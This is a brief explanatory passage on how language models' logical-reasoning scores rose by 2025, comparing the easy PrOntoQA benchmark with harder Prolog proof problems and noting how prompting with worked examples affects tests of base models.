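The stall had ended by 2025, when models reached near-perfect scores. In the follow-up, McGinness and Baumgartner credit these scores to training models explicitly to think before answering. PrOntoQA is too easy to measure much of this progress, since GPT-4 had already reached 99% on it when told to work backwards from the question. The Prolog problems require much deeper proofs, so they are a better test of current models.

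All of these models had post-training, so the comparison can't show what they learned from pre-training alone. But GPT-4 gained 11 points from a prompt with instructions and one worked example. Testers should also show a base model a few solved problems with the steps written out before treating its zero-shot failure as a limit of pre-training.
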